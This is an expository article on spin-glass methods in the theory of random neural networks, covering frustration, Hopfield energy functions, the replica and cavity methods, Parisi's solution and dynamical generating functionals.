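# Spin-glass methods in the theory of random neural networks

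## Frozen random couplings in magnets and neural networks

A spin glass is a magnet whose atoms interact through random forces that stay fixed in time. Some pairs of atoms tend to point the same way and others tend to point in opposite ways, with no regular pattern, so at low temperature the magnetic moments freeze in directions that look random. In the 1970s and 1980s physicists developed mathematical methods for such materials, and they soon applied them to neural networks with random connections. The two systems look alike mathematically, since both have many units, each driven by a weighted sum of the others, with weights drawn at random. Which parts of the theory also hold for neural networks depends largely on whether two units influence each other equally, as they do in magnets but usually do not in the brain.

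### Spins, couplings and frustration

The first spin glasses were alloys. As Altieri and Baity-Jesi explain in *An Introduction to the Theory of Spin Glasses* (2023), experimenters cool a liquid alloy quickly, which traps strongly interacting ions at random positions in the solid. The force between two ions changes sign as the distance between them grows, so the random distances give the forces random signs.

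Models replace each ion with a spin $s_i$, which is either +1 or −1, and give each pair of spins a random number $J_{ij}$, the coupling. The energy is

$$E = -\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j .$$

A positive coupling lowers the energy when its two spins agree, and a negative coupling lowers it when they disagree. The modeller draws the couplings at random once and holds them fixed while the spins change. Physicists call this frozen disorder "quenched", to distinguish it from noise, which constantly takes new values.

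In the best-known model, the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick (SK) model, every spin interacts with every other, and the couplings have mean zero and variance $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of spins. The field on spin $i$ is $\sum_j J_{ij}s_j$. The variances of independent terms add, so $N$ terms of variance $1/N$ give a field of order one however large the system is. With random couplings of a fixed size, the field would grow like $\sqrt{N}$, and with random couplings of size $1/N$, the scaling that suits an ordinary magnet because all the terms have the same sign, it would vanish as $N$ grows.

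Couplings with random signs can conflict. For example, three spins might have couplings of +1 between spins 1 and 2 and between spins 2 and 3, and a coupling of −1 between spins 1 and 3. If spin 1 is up, the first coupling favours spin 2 up, the second then favours spin 3 up, but the third favours spin 3 down. No configuration satisfies all three couplings. Of the eight configurations, six share the lowest energy, −1, and the other two have energy +3. If all three couplings were +1, there would be only two lowest-energy configurations, all up and all down, with energy −3.

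This conflict is called frustration, a term *Frustrated Spin Systems* (2024) credits to the physicist Gérard Toulouse. In *Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians*, Castellani and Cavagna (2005) define a loop as frustrated if the product of the couplings around it is negative. A triangle with two negative couplings is therefore not frustrated, and a system without loops has no frustration, however random its couplings. In the SK model, about half of all triangles are frustrated. This creates a very large number of compromise arrangements of the spins, many of them close in energy, and a cooled spin glass tends to get stuck in one of them.

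### The network equation

Neurons have graded activity where spins have two states. Crisanti and Sompolinsky (2018), in *Path Integral Approach to Random Neural Networks*, study a model that extends one introduced by Shun-ichi Amari in 1972:

$$\frac{dh_i}{dt} = -h_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} J_{ij}\,\phi(g h_j), \qquad \phi(x)=\tanh x .$$

The variable $h_i$ is the potential of neuron $i$, which builds up from the input of the other neurons. The activity of neuron $j$ is $S_j = \phi(gh_j)$, a number between −1 and 1 that represents its firing rate relative to some middle level. The gain $g$ is the slope of the neuron's response at zero input. At low gain the response to a typical input is weak and nearly linear, while at very high gain the neuron acts as a switch, much like a spin. The term $-h_i$ is a leak that makes the potential decay to zero when there is no input, and time is measured in units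 of the time constant of that decay. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is the effect of neuron $j$ on neuron $i$. It is positive for an excitatory connection, negative for an inhibitory one and zero where there is no connection, and $J_{ii}=0$.

The couplings again have mean zero and variance $1/N$, for the same reason as in the magnet. Papers differ in where they put the gain. *Functional methods for disordered neural networks* (Schücker, Goedeke and colleagues, 2016) uses $\tanh(x)$ and couplings of variance $g^2/N$, which is the same model with $x_i = gh_i$.

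Unlike the dynamics of a magnet at a given temperature, the equation contains no noise, so the couplings and the starting state determine every later state.

### Why symmetric couplings give an energy function

Suppose first that $J_{ij}=J_{ji}$ for every pair. Hopfield (1984), in *Neurons with Graded Response Have Collective Computational Properties like Those of Two-State Neurons*, found a quantity that such a network can never increase. For the equation above it reads

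$$E = -\frac12\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}S_iS_j + \frac1g\sum_i\int_0^{S_i}\phi^{-1}(s)\,ds .$$

The first term is the spin-glass energy with graded activities in place of spins. The second adds energy when a neuron's activity is away from zero. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, evaluates the integral for tanh as $S\,\mathrm{atanh}\,S+\frac12\ln(1-S^2)$, which lies between 0 and $\ln 2$. Since the activities are also bounded, $E$ is bounded below.

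To see that it only falls, differentiate with respect to one activity. The derivative of the integral term is $\phi^{-1}(S_i)/g$, which is just $h_i$. With symmetric couplings this gives

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial S_i} = h_i-\sum_j J_{ij}S_j = -\frac{dh_i}{dt}.$$

The chain rule, with $dS_i/dt = g\,\phi'(gh_i)\,dh_i/dt$, then gives

$$\frac{dE}{dt}=\sum_i\frac{\partial E}{\partial S_i}\frac{dS_i}{dt} = -\sum_i g\,\phi'(gh_i)\left(\frac{dh_i}{dt}\right)^2\le 0 .$$

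The slope $\phi'$ is always positive, so $E$ keeps falling until every $dh_i/dt$ is zero and the network comes to rest. Motion that always lowers an energy function, apart from the effects of noise, is called relaxational.

Crisanti and Sompolinsky write the symmetric case as gradient descent, $dh_i/dt=-\partial E/\partial h_i$, with the energy $\frac12\sum_i h_i^2-\frac12\sum_{ij}J_{ij}S_iS_j$. Differentiating that energy puts an extra factor $g\,\phi'(gh_i)$ in front of the coupling term, so the result is not the network equation. Their conclusion that symmetric networks converge to stable fixed points still holds, because Hopfield's energy function decreases as the network evolves, though not along the steepest path. Hopfield noted this under a contour map for two neurons, where the paths do not in general cross the energy contours at right angles. The difference matters once noise is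 added, because white noise of constant strength does not in general bring the symmetric network to thermal equilibrium with energy $E$.

Without symmetry, the same calculation leaves one more term:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = -\sum_i g\,\phi'(gh_i)\left(\frac{dh_i}{dt}\right)^2+\frac12\sum_{i,j}(J_{ij}-J_{ji})\,S_j\frac{dS_i}{dt}.$$

The new term can have either sign, so $E$ may rise. This shows only that one candidate energy fails, and some asymmetric networks, such as a purely feedforward chain, do settle down. But the states of others never stop changing, so not every asymmetric network has an energy function.

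A ring of three neurons is enough to show how the symmetry of the couplings affects whether a network settles. If each neuron inhibits the next with a coupling of −1 and there are no couplings in the other direction, the only fixed point is zero activity. For $g>2$ that point is unstable, and from almost any starting state the activity eventually circulates round the ring indefinitely. Adding couplings of −1 in the reverse direction makes the triangle symmetric and frustrated. Hopfield's argument then applies, and the network settles to a fixed point.

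Non-relaxational dynamics, meaning motion with no energy function behind it, thus allows a richer set of outcomes:

- A fixed point is a state at which every time derivative is zero.
- A limit cycle is a closed path that the network repeats with a fixed period, and that nearby paths approach if it is stable.
- Chaos is bounded motion that never settles into a repeating pattern and in which two almost identical starting states separate exponentially fast. The long-run rate of separation is the maximal Lyapunov exponent, which is positive in a chaotic network.

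In large networks with independent couplings, the theory predicts that chaos begins at $g=1$. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) starts from this result.

The energy argument does not determine how much asymmetry a network can have before it behaves noticeably differently from a symmetric one. Hopfield expected approximate symmetry to be enough in practice, but his evidence for the graded network was slight. It consisted of unpublished simulations with some random couplings removed, and experiments on a circuit of six "neurons" in which an antisymmetric part of the couplings produced sequences of states.

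### Correlation and response

When a network never comes to rest, a list of its resting states says little about what it does. Theories of its dynamics work with two functions of time instead. The correlation function compares activity at two moments, averaged over units:

$$C(t,t')=\frac1N\sum_i S_i(t)\,S_i(t').$$

If $C$ falls quickly as the two times move apart, the network's activity soon bears little resemblance to its earlier state. If $C$ stays high, the activity is nearly frozen.

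The response function measures the effect of a small push. Add a term $b_i(t)$ to the right-hand side of the equation for neuron $i$, switch it on for an instant at time $t'$, and divide the later change in activity by the strength of the push:

$$R(t,t')=\frac1N\sum_i\left.\frac{\delta S_i(t)}{\delta b_i(t')}\right|_{b=0}.$$

$R$ is zero for $t<t'$ because a push cannot affect the past. In a system with noise, both definitions include an average over the noise.

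For a magnet in thermal equilibrium these two functions carry the same information. The fluctuation-dissipation theorem, in units where Boltzmann's constant is one, is

$$R(t-t')=-\frac1T\,\frac{dC(t-t')}{dt}\qquad (t>t'),$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $R$ is now the response to a small magnetic field. In words, the way spontaneous fluctuations die away determines how the system reacts to a small disturbance. Anyone who has calculated $C$ gets $R$ for free.

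Besides an energy function, the theorem requires noise whose strength matches the temperature and a system that has had time to reach equilibrium. Spins with symmetric couplings that flip at random, with the probabilities statistical mechanics prescribes, meet the noise condition but can still be out of equilibrium. *Out of equilibrium dynamics in spin-glasses and other glassy systems* (Bouchaud, Cugliandolo and colleagues, 1997) describes how spin glasses violate the theorem in that state. The random network's equation has no noise and therefore no temperature to put into the formula. Adding noise does not generally make the theorem hold if the couplings are asymmetric, because the resulting steady state is not thermal equilibrium. A theory of such networks has to find $C$ and $R$ separately.

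### Why the particular draw of couplings does not matter

Each spin-glass sample and each random network has its own couplings, so a theory whose results held for only one sample would be of little use. In practice, large samples made in the same way behave alike. Physicists call a quantity self-averaging if its variation from sample to sample vanishes as the system grows.

In a simple argument for magnets with short-range forces, Castellani and Cavagna divide the sample into many large blocks. The blocks interact only across their surfaces, which contribute little to the total free energy (the quantity from which the equilibrium properties follow). The free energy is therefore nearly a sum of independent random numbers, and the variance of the free energy per spin falls like $1/N$.

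A network in which every neuron can connect to every other needs a different argument, because it has no blocks or surfaces. The input to a neuron, $\sum_j J_{ij}S_j$, is a sum of very many small terms. If these are nearly independent, the central limit theorem makes the input Gaussian. Its statistics then depend on the couplings only through their mean and variance, and also on the average activity of the population.

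*Universality in randomly connected neural networks* (Touboul, 2026) tested this in simulations of a noisy version of the network. The simulations kept the starting states and noise the same but drew the couplings from three very different distributions: Gaussian, values of equal size and random sign, and a skewed log-normal. Individual neurons followed different paths in different networks, but the distribution of activity over the population and the correlation function stayed the same and matched the predicted limit. This is why the theory works with averages such as $C$ and $R$ and does not try to predict the activity of any single neuron.

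This reasoning depends heavily on the assumption of near independence. The mathematicians Stuart Geman and Chii-Ruey Hwang, who first posed the problem for neural networks in the early 1980s, remarked that the results were easy to anticipate but surprisingly hard to prove. When couplings are symmetric, neuron $i$ affects neuron $j$ through the same number $J_{ij}$ that carries the effect back, so $S_j$ is no longer independent of the coupling that multiplies it, and the theory needs a correction for this feedback. Heavy-tailed couplings, with so many extreme values that their variance is infinite, cause a different problem because a few very strong connections dominate each neuron's input. Touboul conjectures that population averages still converge in this case, but that the statistics of a single neuron still depend on the particular draw of the couplings.

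### Two differences between spin glasses and the brain

Haim Sompolinsky, one of the physicists who applied these methods to neural networks, described the analogy and its limits in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Networks* (*Physics Today*, December 1988). He wrote that both systems have positive and negative couplings, no crystalline order, and many partners for each unit, about 10,000 for a typical neuron in the cortex. He then named two major differences.

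Real neural connections are not purely random, because genes and learning build correlations into them. These correlations change the dynamics and give the network its useful abilities. Real connections are also not symmetric, and often only one of $J_{ij}$ and $J_{ji}$ is nonzero. Sompolinsky pointed out that equilibrium statistical mechanics applies to neural networks only if the couplings are symmetric.

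The second difference is easier to model because a single number can describe it. The symmetry parameter $\rho$ is the correlation between $J_{ij}$ and $J_{ji}$, which is 1 for symmetric couplings and 0 for independent ones. *Topological Origin of the Diversity of Timescales in Recurrent Neural Circuits* (2026) uses the same kind of network equation with an adjustable correlation of this sort, and it also lets some neurons have many more connections than others. This uneven wiring partly addresses the first difference, but it is still drawn at random, whereas learning ties each coupling to the activity of the neurons it joins.

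## The replica solution of the spin glass, 1975 to 1984

In 1975 Sam Edwards and Philip Anderson published a theory of spin glasses in which each spin sits on a lattice and interacts only with its nearest neighbours. David Sherrington, who had been discussing the work with Edwards, wanted a related model he could solve exactly to check the approximations. As Charbonneau recounts in *From the replica trick to the replica symmetry breaking technique* (2022), Sherrington knew that mean-field theory, which replaces the neighbours of a spin by their average effect, should be exact if every spin interacts equally with every other. He and Scott Kirkpatrick published the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick (SK) model later that year. Their solution worked at high temperature but failed at low temperature. Giorgio Parisi found the correct low-temperature solution in 1979, and physicists took several more years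 to work out what it meant.

### Averaging a logarithm

Sherrington and Kirkpatrick drew the couplings of their model from a Gaussian distribution. At temperature $T=1/\beta$, a configuration with energy $E$ occurs with probability $e^{-\beta E}/Z$, where the partition function $Z=\sum_s e^{-\beta E}$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The free energy per spin is $-\log Z/(\beta N)$, and its derivatives give the energy and the entropy. Since the free energy is self-averaging, it is enough to find $\overline{\log Z}$, where the bar means an average over the couplings.

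Averaging $Z$ itself is much easier and gives $\overline Z\approx 2^N e^{N\beta^2/4}$. But $Z$ is exponentially large in $N$, so a few atypical samples with very large $Z$ can dominate the average. Below $T\approx0.6$ the formula implies a negative entropy, $\log 2-1/(4T^2)$ per spin. Charbonneau traces the physical argument for averaging $\log Z$ instead to Robert Brout, who pointed out in 1959 that impurities frozen into a solid cannot adjust to the spins. The sum over spins and the logarithm must therefore come before the average over impurities.

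### The replica method

The method starts from the fact that $Z^n=e^{n\log Z}\approx 1+n\log Z$ when $n$ is small, so

$$\overline{\log Z}=\lim_{n\to0}\frac{\overline{Z^n}-1}{n}.$$

This is true for real $n$, but $\overline{Z^n}$ is only easy to calculate when $n$ is a whole number. The trick is to do the calculation for whole $n$ and then treat $n$ in the result as a number that can shrink to zero. (Much later, theorists used the same trick to count the fixed points of neural networks.)

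For whole $n$, $Z^n$ is the partition function of $n$ copies, or replicas, of one sample:

$$Z^n=\sum_{s^1,\dots,s^n}\exp\Big(\beta\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\sum_{a=1}^n s_i^as_j^a\Big).$$

The copies do not interact, but they all have the same couplings. Each coupling now appears once in the exponent, multiplied by some number $x$, and a Gaussian variable of variance $1/N$ satisfies $\overline{e^{Jx}}=e^{x^2/2N}$. Averaging over every coupling gives, for large $N$,

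$$\overline{Z^n}\simeq\sum_{s^1,\dots,s^n}\exp N\Big(\frac{n\beta^2}{4}+\frac{\beta^2}{2}\sum_{a<b}Q_{ab}^2\Big),\qquad Q_{ab}=\frac1N\sum_i s_i^as_i^b .$$

The random couplings have disappeared, and the copies now attract one another because copies with the same couplings tend to favour the same configurations. The quantity $Q_{ab}$ is the overlap of copies $a$ and $b$. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if every spin is reversed, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

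The squares still tie all the sites together. A Gaussian integral for each pair of copies removes them, a calculation that *Inverse problems in spin models* (2010) sets out in detail:

$$\overline{Z^n}\simeq\int\prod_{a<b}dq_{ab}\,\exp N\Big(\frac{n\beta^2}{4}-\frac{\beta^2}{2}\sum_{a<b}q_{ab}^2+\log\sum_{s^1,\dots,s^n}e^{\beta^2\sum_{a<b}q_{ab}s^as^b}\Big).$$

The inner sum runs over only $n$ spins, one from each copy at a single site. This reduces the problem from $N$ spins with random couplings to an $n\times n$ matrix of overlaps. For large $N$, the integral comes almost entirely from a stationary point of the exponent, the saddle point, where each $q_{ab}$ equals the average of $s^as^b$ in the inner sum.

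The saddle-point method takes $N$ to infinity before $n$ goes to zero, whereas the original identity takes the limits in the opposite order. Richard Palmer and Leo van Hemmen later examined this exchange and found no problem with it, so the error in the first solution had another source.

### The replica-symmetric solution

The copies are identical by construction, so Sherrington and Kirkpatrick assumed that every pair has the same overlap, $q_{ab}=q$. The sum over pairs then becomes half the square of $\sum_a s^a$, apart from a constant, and one more Gaussian variable $z$, with mean zero and variance one, makes the copies independent again. As $n\to0$,

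$$\frac{\overline{\log Z}}{N}=\log2+\mathbb E_z\log\cosh(\beta\sqrt q\,z)+\frac{\beta^2}{4}(1-q)^2,\qquad q=\mathbb E_z\tanh^2(\beta\sqrt q\,z),$$

where $\mathbb E_z$ is the average over $z$. The limit has an odd side effect. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of copies, which is a negative number when $n$ lies between 0 and 1, so the correct $q$ below the transition maximises the free energy where one would normally look for a minimum.

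The value $q=0$ always solves the equation. Expanding the right-hand side for small $q$ gives $q=\beta^2q-2\beta^4q^2+\dots$, so there is another solution near zero, $q\approx(\beta^2-1)/2\beta^4$, which is positive only if $\beta>1$. The model therefore has a transition at $T=1$, and just below it $q\approx1-T$. The quantity $q$ is the average of $m_i^2$, where $m_i=\langle s_i\rangle$ is the thermal average of spin $i$. In the frozen phase each spin has a preferred direction, and these directions cancel in the total magnetisation but not in $q$.

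The solution fails near zero temperature, where the equation gives $1-q\approx\sqrt{2/\pi}\,T$. The energy per spin, $-\frac{\beta}{2}(1-q^2)$, tends to $-\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx-0.798$. The entropy per spin is the average entropy of single spins with magnetisations $m_i$, which goes to zero, minus $(1-q)^2/4T^2$, which tends to $1/2\pi$. The entropy per spin therefore tends to about −0.16, the value that *The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick spin glass model in the presence of a random field* (2014) also gives. A negative value is impossible, because the entropy of two-state spins is roughly the logarithm of the number of configurations they visit, and that number is at least one.

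The energy was also wrong, though less seriously. Parisi (2007), in *Mean field theory of spin glasses*, compares the predicted −0.798 with values of −0.765 ± 0.01 from early simulations and −0.7633 ± 0.0001 from later ones. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick knew about the negative entropy when they submitted their paper. David Thouless, who refereed it, at first suspected an error in the calculation, but he had it checked and found none. By November 1975 he had written to Anderson that he suspected the assumption that all pairs of copies are equivalent.

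### The cavity method and the reaction term

Many physicists distrusted the limit of zero copies, and in the summer of 1976 a group met in Aspen, Colorado, to solve the model without it. Kirkpatrick (2014), in *Spin Glasses and Frustration*, recalls that on several evenings they reached a solution over beer and wrote a preprint, then found faults in the solution the next day. The only result to survive was the set of equations by Thouless, Anderson and Palmer, usually called the TAP equations.

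The clearest derivation uses the cavity method. Take a system of $N$ spins with magnetisations $m_i^c$ and add one more spin, number 0, with fresh random couplings. The old spins produce a field $h=\sum_iJ_{0i}m_i^c$ at the new site. The fresh couplings are independent of the old magnetisations, so $h$ is Gaussian with variance $q$. If the old spins are only weakly correlated with each other, the new one has magnetisation $m_0=\tanh(\beta h)$. In a large system the new spin should be no different statistically from the others, so the average of $m_0^2$ must be $q$ again:

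$$q=\mathbb E_z\tanh^2(\beta\sqrt q\,z).$$

This is the replica-symmetric equation, derived without replicas. The derivation also gives the Gaussian variable a physical meaning, since $\sqrt q\,z$ is the field that would act on a spin if the spin had no influence on its neighbours.

In the complete system the spin does influence them. It adds a field $J_{i0}m_0$ to spin $i$, and this changes the magnetisation of spin $i$ by $\beta(1-m_i^2)J_{i0}m_0$. To write $h$ in terms of the actual magnetisations, one has to subtract these changes:

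$$h=\sum_iJ_{0i}m_i-\beta m_0\sum_iJ_{0i}J_{i0}(1-m_i^2).$$

The last term is the Onsager reaction term, and it removes the part of the field that spin 0 has itself caused. Each change is tiny, of order $1/\sqrt N$, but there are $N$ of them. If the couplings are symmetric, $J_{0i}J_{i0}=J_{0i}^2$, which is always positive and has average $1/N$. The contributions add up, and every spin obeys the TAP equation

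$$m_i=\tanh\Big[\beta\Big(\sum_jJ_{ij}m_j-\beta(1-q)m_i\Big)\Big].$$

If $J_{0i}$ and $J_{i0}$ were independent, their products would have random signs, and the sum would be of order $1/\sqrt N$ and vanish in a large system. For couplings with symmetry parameter $\rho$, the average product is $\rho/N$, so the effect is proportional to $\rho$ if the single-spin responses stay the same. Mézard (2023), in *Spin glass theory and its new challenge*, keeps the order of the indices in the correction, which makes the return path easy to see. The exact coefficient for asymmetric couplings needs a dynamical calculation, because there is no equilibrium distribution from which to derive the response $\beta(1-m_i^2)$. In that calculation, the reaction term becomes a dependence of each unit on its own past.

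Ordinary magnets do not need the reaction term. Their couplings are of order $1/N$, as *Against temperature chaos in naive Thouless-Anderson-Palmer equations* points out, so the sum of $N$ squared couplings vanishes for large $N$. In the SK model, the term halves the transition temperature. Near the transition the magnetisations are small and the equation for them becomes linear. The largest eigenvalue of the coupling matrix is 2, so without the reaction term the spins would freeze at $T=2$. With the term, a small non-zero solution requires an eigenvalue equal to $T+1/T$. The largest eigenvalue meets this condition at $T=1$, in agreement with the replica result.

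The derivation assumed weak correlations between spins. *Cavity Method* (2014) equates this assumption with replica symmetry and concludes that the TAP equations are correct only at high temperature. In Parisi and Mézard's wider view, the equations also hold at low temperature within each of the many states where the spins can freeze. The equations then have many solutions, and the simple cavity argument fails because it assumed only one.

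### Do two copies stay alike?

In 1977 Thouless asked his student Jairo de Almeida to test the assumption that all overlaps are equal. They calculated how the exponent in the replica integral curves around the replica-symmetric saddle point, and found that the point is stable only if

$$1-\beta^2\,\mathbb E_z\,\mathrm{sech}^4(\beta\sqrt q\,z)>0 .$$

The cavity picture shows where this comes from. Suppose two copies of the same sample have slightly different magnetisations, so that the fields on spin $i$ differ by a small amount $\delta h_i$. The magnetisations then differ by $\beta\,\mathrm{sech}^2(\beta h_i)\,\delta h_i$. These differences pass through the random couplings and produce new differences in the fields on other spins. Since the couplings have random signs, it is the squares that add up, and on each pass the mean squared difference is multiplied by

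$$\alpha=\beta^2\,\mathbb E_z\,\mathrm{sech}^4(\beta\sqrt q\,z).$$

If $\alpha<1$, the difference between the copies dies out. If $\alpha>1$, even a very small difference grows, and a single overlap $q$ can no longer describe every pair of copies. Later work found a condition of the same form at the onset of chaos in neural networks.

*A quantitative replica-symmetric bound for Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (Kusuoka and Nakajima, 2026) proves an exact version of this picture for a model in a magnetic field. In the region $\alpha<1$, the sum of the squared correlations between spins, divided by $N$, tends to $\alpha/[\beta^2(1-\alpha)]$. The factor $1/(1-\alpha)$ is the series $1+\alpha+\alpha^2+\dots$, with one term for each pass through the couplings, and it diverges as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

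Without a magnetic field, $q=0$ above the transition, so $\alpha=1/T^2<1$. Just below the transition, $\alpha\approx1+\frac43(1-T)^2$, and $\alpha$ stays above 1 at all lower temperatures. The replica-symmetric solution is therefore unstable at every temperature below $T=1$, whereas its entropy becomes negative only below about $T=0.3$. The instability is very weak near the transition. At $T=0.9$, $\alpha$ exceeds 1 by only about 0.01, which helps to explain why the thermodynamic predictions agreed well with simulations down to about $T=0.4$.

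### Parisi's function

Thouless thought there must be infinitely many ways to make the copies inequivalent, and saw little chance of finding the right one. In 1978 André Blandin tried dividing them into pairs. Parisi, a particle physicist who had come across the replica method while working on another problem, arrived at the same idea independently and extended it to groups of $m$ copies. Two copies in the same group have overlap $q_1$, and copies in different groups have a smaller overlap $q_0$. Large groups corrected the entropy but did not change the energy. Parisi made his breakthrough by letting $m$ be a fraction between 0 and 1.

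In the limit $n\to0$, the group size $m$ can be a fraction such as $1/2$, and it is the probability that two copies have the smaller overlap. Each copy has the smaller overlap with the $n-m$ copies outside its group. These make up a fraction $(n-m)/(n-1)$ of the other copies, which tends to $m$ as $n\to0$.

This first step raises the zero-temperature entropy from about −0.16 to about −0.01. Parisi then divided each group into smaller groups and repeated the division. According to *Replica Symmetry Breaking in Attractor Neural Network Models*, the entropy stays negative after any finite number of divisions and reaches zero only with infinitely many. The list of overlaps then becomes a continuous function $q(x)$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. The value of $x$ at which $q(x)$ reaches a given overlap is the probability that two copies have a smaller overlap. Parisi's calculation gave a ground-state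 energy of −0.7633 ± 0.0001 and an entropy consistent with zero. One referee found the construction incomprehensible but recommended publication because the results were good.

The physical interpretation came in the following years. At low temperature the configurations of a sample fall into many separate states, each with its own set of magnetisations. Several of these states have appreciable probability at once, because their total free energies differ by amounts that do not grow with $N$. Two copies may land in the same state or in different ones, and this is why their overlap varies. Unlike the free energy, the distribution of overlaps also differs between samples, however large they are. Only its average over samples, $P(q)$, is a fixed property of the model. (Without a magnetic field every state has a mirror image with all its spins reversed. The usual convention counts only one of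 the two.)

Mézard uses this picture to explain why, in experiments, a spin glass cooled in a small magnetic field ends up with a larger magnetisation than one exposed to the same field only after cooling. If the sample stays in one state, its magnetisation per unit field is $\beta(1-q_{\max})$, where $q_{\max}$ is the overlap of two configurations from the same state. If it can reach all the states, the average overlap replaces $q_{\max}$ in this formula. The average overlap is smaller, so the response is larger.

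The states are also nested. Zecchina and Perrupato (2026), in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, state the rule that among the three overlaps between any three states, the two smallest are equal. Overlaps of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 can occur, but 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 cannot. Mathematicians call a set with this property ultrametric. The states are like the youngest generation of a family tree, and the overlap of two states depends only on how far back their nearest common ancestor lies. The tree came from Parisi's way of dividing the copies, even though the couplings of the SK model have no structure. In 1986, as *The Renormalization Group for Disordered Systems* (2013) notes, Marc Mézard and colleagues derived the same solution without replicas.

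### How mathematicians proved the formula

The replica method remains unproved as a general procedure, but its answer for the SK model is now a theorem. Francesco Guerra took the main step in 2003 by changing the model gradually into one that is easy to solve. The replica-symmetric version, which Kusuoka and Nakajima also use, starts with independent spins in random fields of variance $q$ (at $s=0$) and ends with the SK model (at $s=1$). Writing $\Phi_{RS}$ for the replica-symmetric value of $\overline{\log Z}/N$, one finds for large $N$

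$$\frac{\overline{\log Z}}{N}=\Phi_{RS}-\frac{\beta^2}{4}\int_0^1\overline{\big\langle(Q_{12}-q)^2\big\rangle_s}\,ds .$$

The integrand is the mean squared deviation from $q$ of the overlap between two copies. It cannot be negative, so $\Phi_{RS}$ is never below the true value, and $\Phi_{RS}$ is exact only if two copies nearly always have overlap $q$. At zero temperature, the inequality implies that the true ground-state energy is at least −0.798, which is consistent with the simulations.

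Guerra then replaced the independent fields with fields correlated according to Parisi's tree, and obtained a similar bound for every possible function $q(x)$. In 2006 Michel Talagrand proved that the best of these bounds is exact. In terms of $x(q)$, the probability that the overlap is at most $q$, the result is

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{\overline{\log Z}}{N}=\min_{x(\cdot)}\Big[\log2+u(0,0)-\frac{\beta^2}{2}\int_0^1q\,x(q)\,dq\Big],$$

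where $u(q,h)$ is the contribution of one spin in a field $h$ at level $q$ of the tree. It solves

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial q}+\frac{\beta^2}{2}\Big[\frac{\partial^2u}{\partial h^2}+x(q)\Big(\frac{\partial u}{\partial h}\Big)^2\Big]=0,\qquad u(1,h)=\log\cosh h .$$

If $x$ jumps from 0 to 1 at a single overlap, the expression reduces to the replica-symmetric one.

The theorem left open which function gives the minimum, and two results from 2026 settled most of what physicists had predicted about it. Lopatto (2026), in *Replica symmetry up to the de Almeida-Thouless line in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, proved that in a magnetic field a function with a single jump gives the minimum whenever $\alpha\le1$ (with the field added to $\beta\sqrt q\,z$). Earlier work had shown that this fails when $\alpha>1$, so de Almeida and Thouless's condition marks the exact boundary. Kusuoka and Nakajima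 proved that the overlap of two copies fluctuates by only about $1/\sqrt N$ inside this boundary, and they checked their proof by computer in the language Lean.

Lopatto (2026) proved in *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* that, in zero field, the overlaps fill an interval from 0 to a maximum at every temperature below $T=1$, as Parisi's infinite hierarchy requires. The probability that two copies have the maximum overlap always exceeds $\sqrt2-1$, about 0.41. The proof also confirms that the solution is only just stable, since $\alpha$, calculated with the magnetisations inside a single state, equals exactly 1 at every temperature below the transition. Physicists call such a state marginal. In a large system its free energy is almost flat in some directions, so very little pulls the spins back if they drift that way.

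## Spin-glass dynamics without replicas, 1978 to 1993

Parisi's solution gave the right energy, but it relied on letting the number $n$ of copies of the system, called replicas, shrink to zero, and around 1980 nobody could explain why that worked. Some physicists tried to avoid replicas by following the spins over time and calculating thermal averages from their long-time behavior. Sompolinsky and Zippelius (1982), in *Relaxational dynamics of the Edwards-Anderson model*, gave two reasons for this approach: it does not need the limit $n\to0$, and many of the most distinctive properties of real spin glasses concern change over time.

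If an experimenter cools a spin glass in a magnetic field, waits, and then switches the field off, the magnetisation decays very slowly, and it decays more slowly after a longer wait. The sample does not reach thermal equilibrium in the time available, so an equilibrium theory cannot fully describe it.

Shang-keng Ma and Joseph Rudnick proposed a dynamical theory in 1978. Like its first successors, it described the frozen phase by a single number $q$, so it had the same instability as the replica-symmetric solution. Later theories used the technique from Cirano De Dominicis's 1978 paper "Dynamics as a substitute for replicas".

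### A generating functional that always equals one

Take a single variable $x$ that moves under a force $f(x)$, a small external push $h(t)$ and thermal noise $\zeta(t)$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=f(x)+h(t)+\zeta(t),\qquad \langle\zeta(t)\zeta(t')\rangle=2T\,\delta(t-t').$$

If time advances in short steps of length $\Delta$, this becomes $x_{k+1}=x_k+\Delta[f(x_k)+h_k]+\zeta_k$, where each $\zeta_k$ is an independent Gaussian number of variance $2T\Delta$. Once the noise and the starting point are known, only one path is possible. The probability density of a path is therefore a product of delta functions, one for each step, that impose the equation of motion:

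$$P(x\,|\,\zeta)=\prod_k\delta\big(x_{k+1}-x_k-\Delta[f(x_k)+h_k]-\zeta_k\big).$$

This density integrates to one for any force. The last point of the path appears in only one delta function, so integrating over it gives 1. The same is then true of the point before it, and so on back to the start. (This uses the force at the beginning of each step, which is called the Ito convention. If one uses the midpoint instead, an additional factor in the density keeps the total equal to one.)

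To average over the noise, write each delta function as an integral over a new variable, $\delta(y)=\int\frac{d\hat x}{2\pi}e^{-i\hat xy}$. The noise then appears only in the factors $e^{i\hat x_k\zeta_k}$, and the average of each is $e^{-T\Delta\hat x_k^2}$. With one more term, $i\psi x$, to generate averages of $x$, the result for small $\Delta$ is

$$Z[\psi,h]=\int Dx\,D\hat x\;\exp\int dt\,\Big[-T\hat x^2-i\hat x\Big(\frac{dx}{dt}-f(x)-h\Big)+i\psi x\Big].$$

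Here $\int Dx\,D\hat x$ means an integral over all paths of both variables. The function $Z$ is the generating functional, and its derivatives with respect to $\psi$, taken at $\psi=0$, give the averages of $x$ and of its products at different times. A derivative with respect to the push $h(t')$ brings down a factor $i\hat x(t')$, so the response function is

$$R(t,t')=\langle x(t)\,i\hat x(t')\rangle .$$

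This is why physicists call $\hat x$ the response field. For a linear force, $f=-\mu x$, the integral is Gaussian. After a long time it gives $C=(T/\mu)\,e^{-\mu(t-t')}$ and $R=e^{-\mu(t-t')}$, which satisfy the fluctuation-dissipation theorem.

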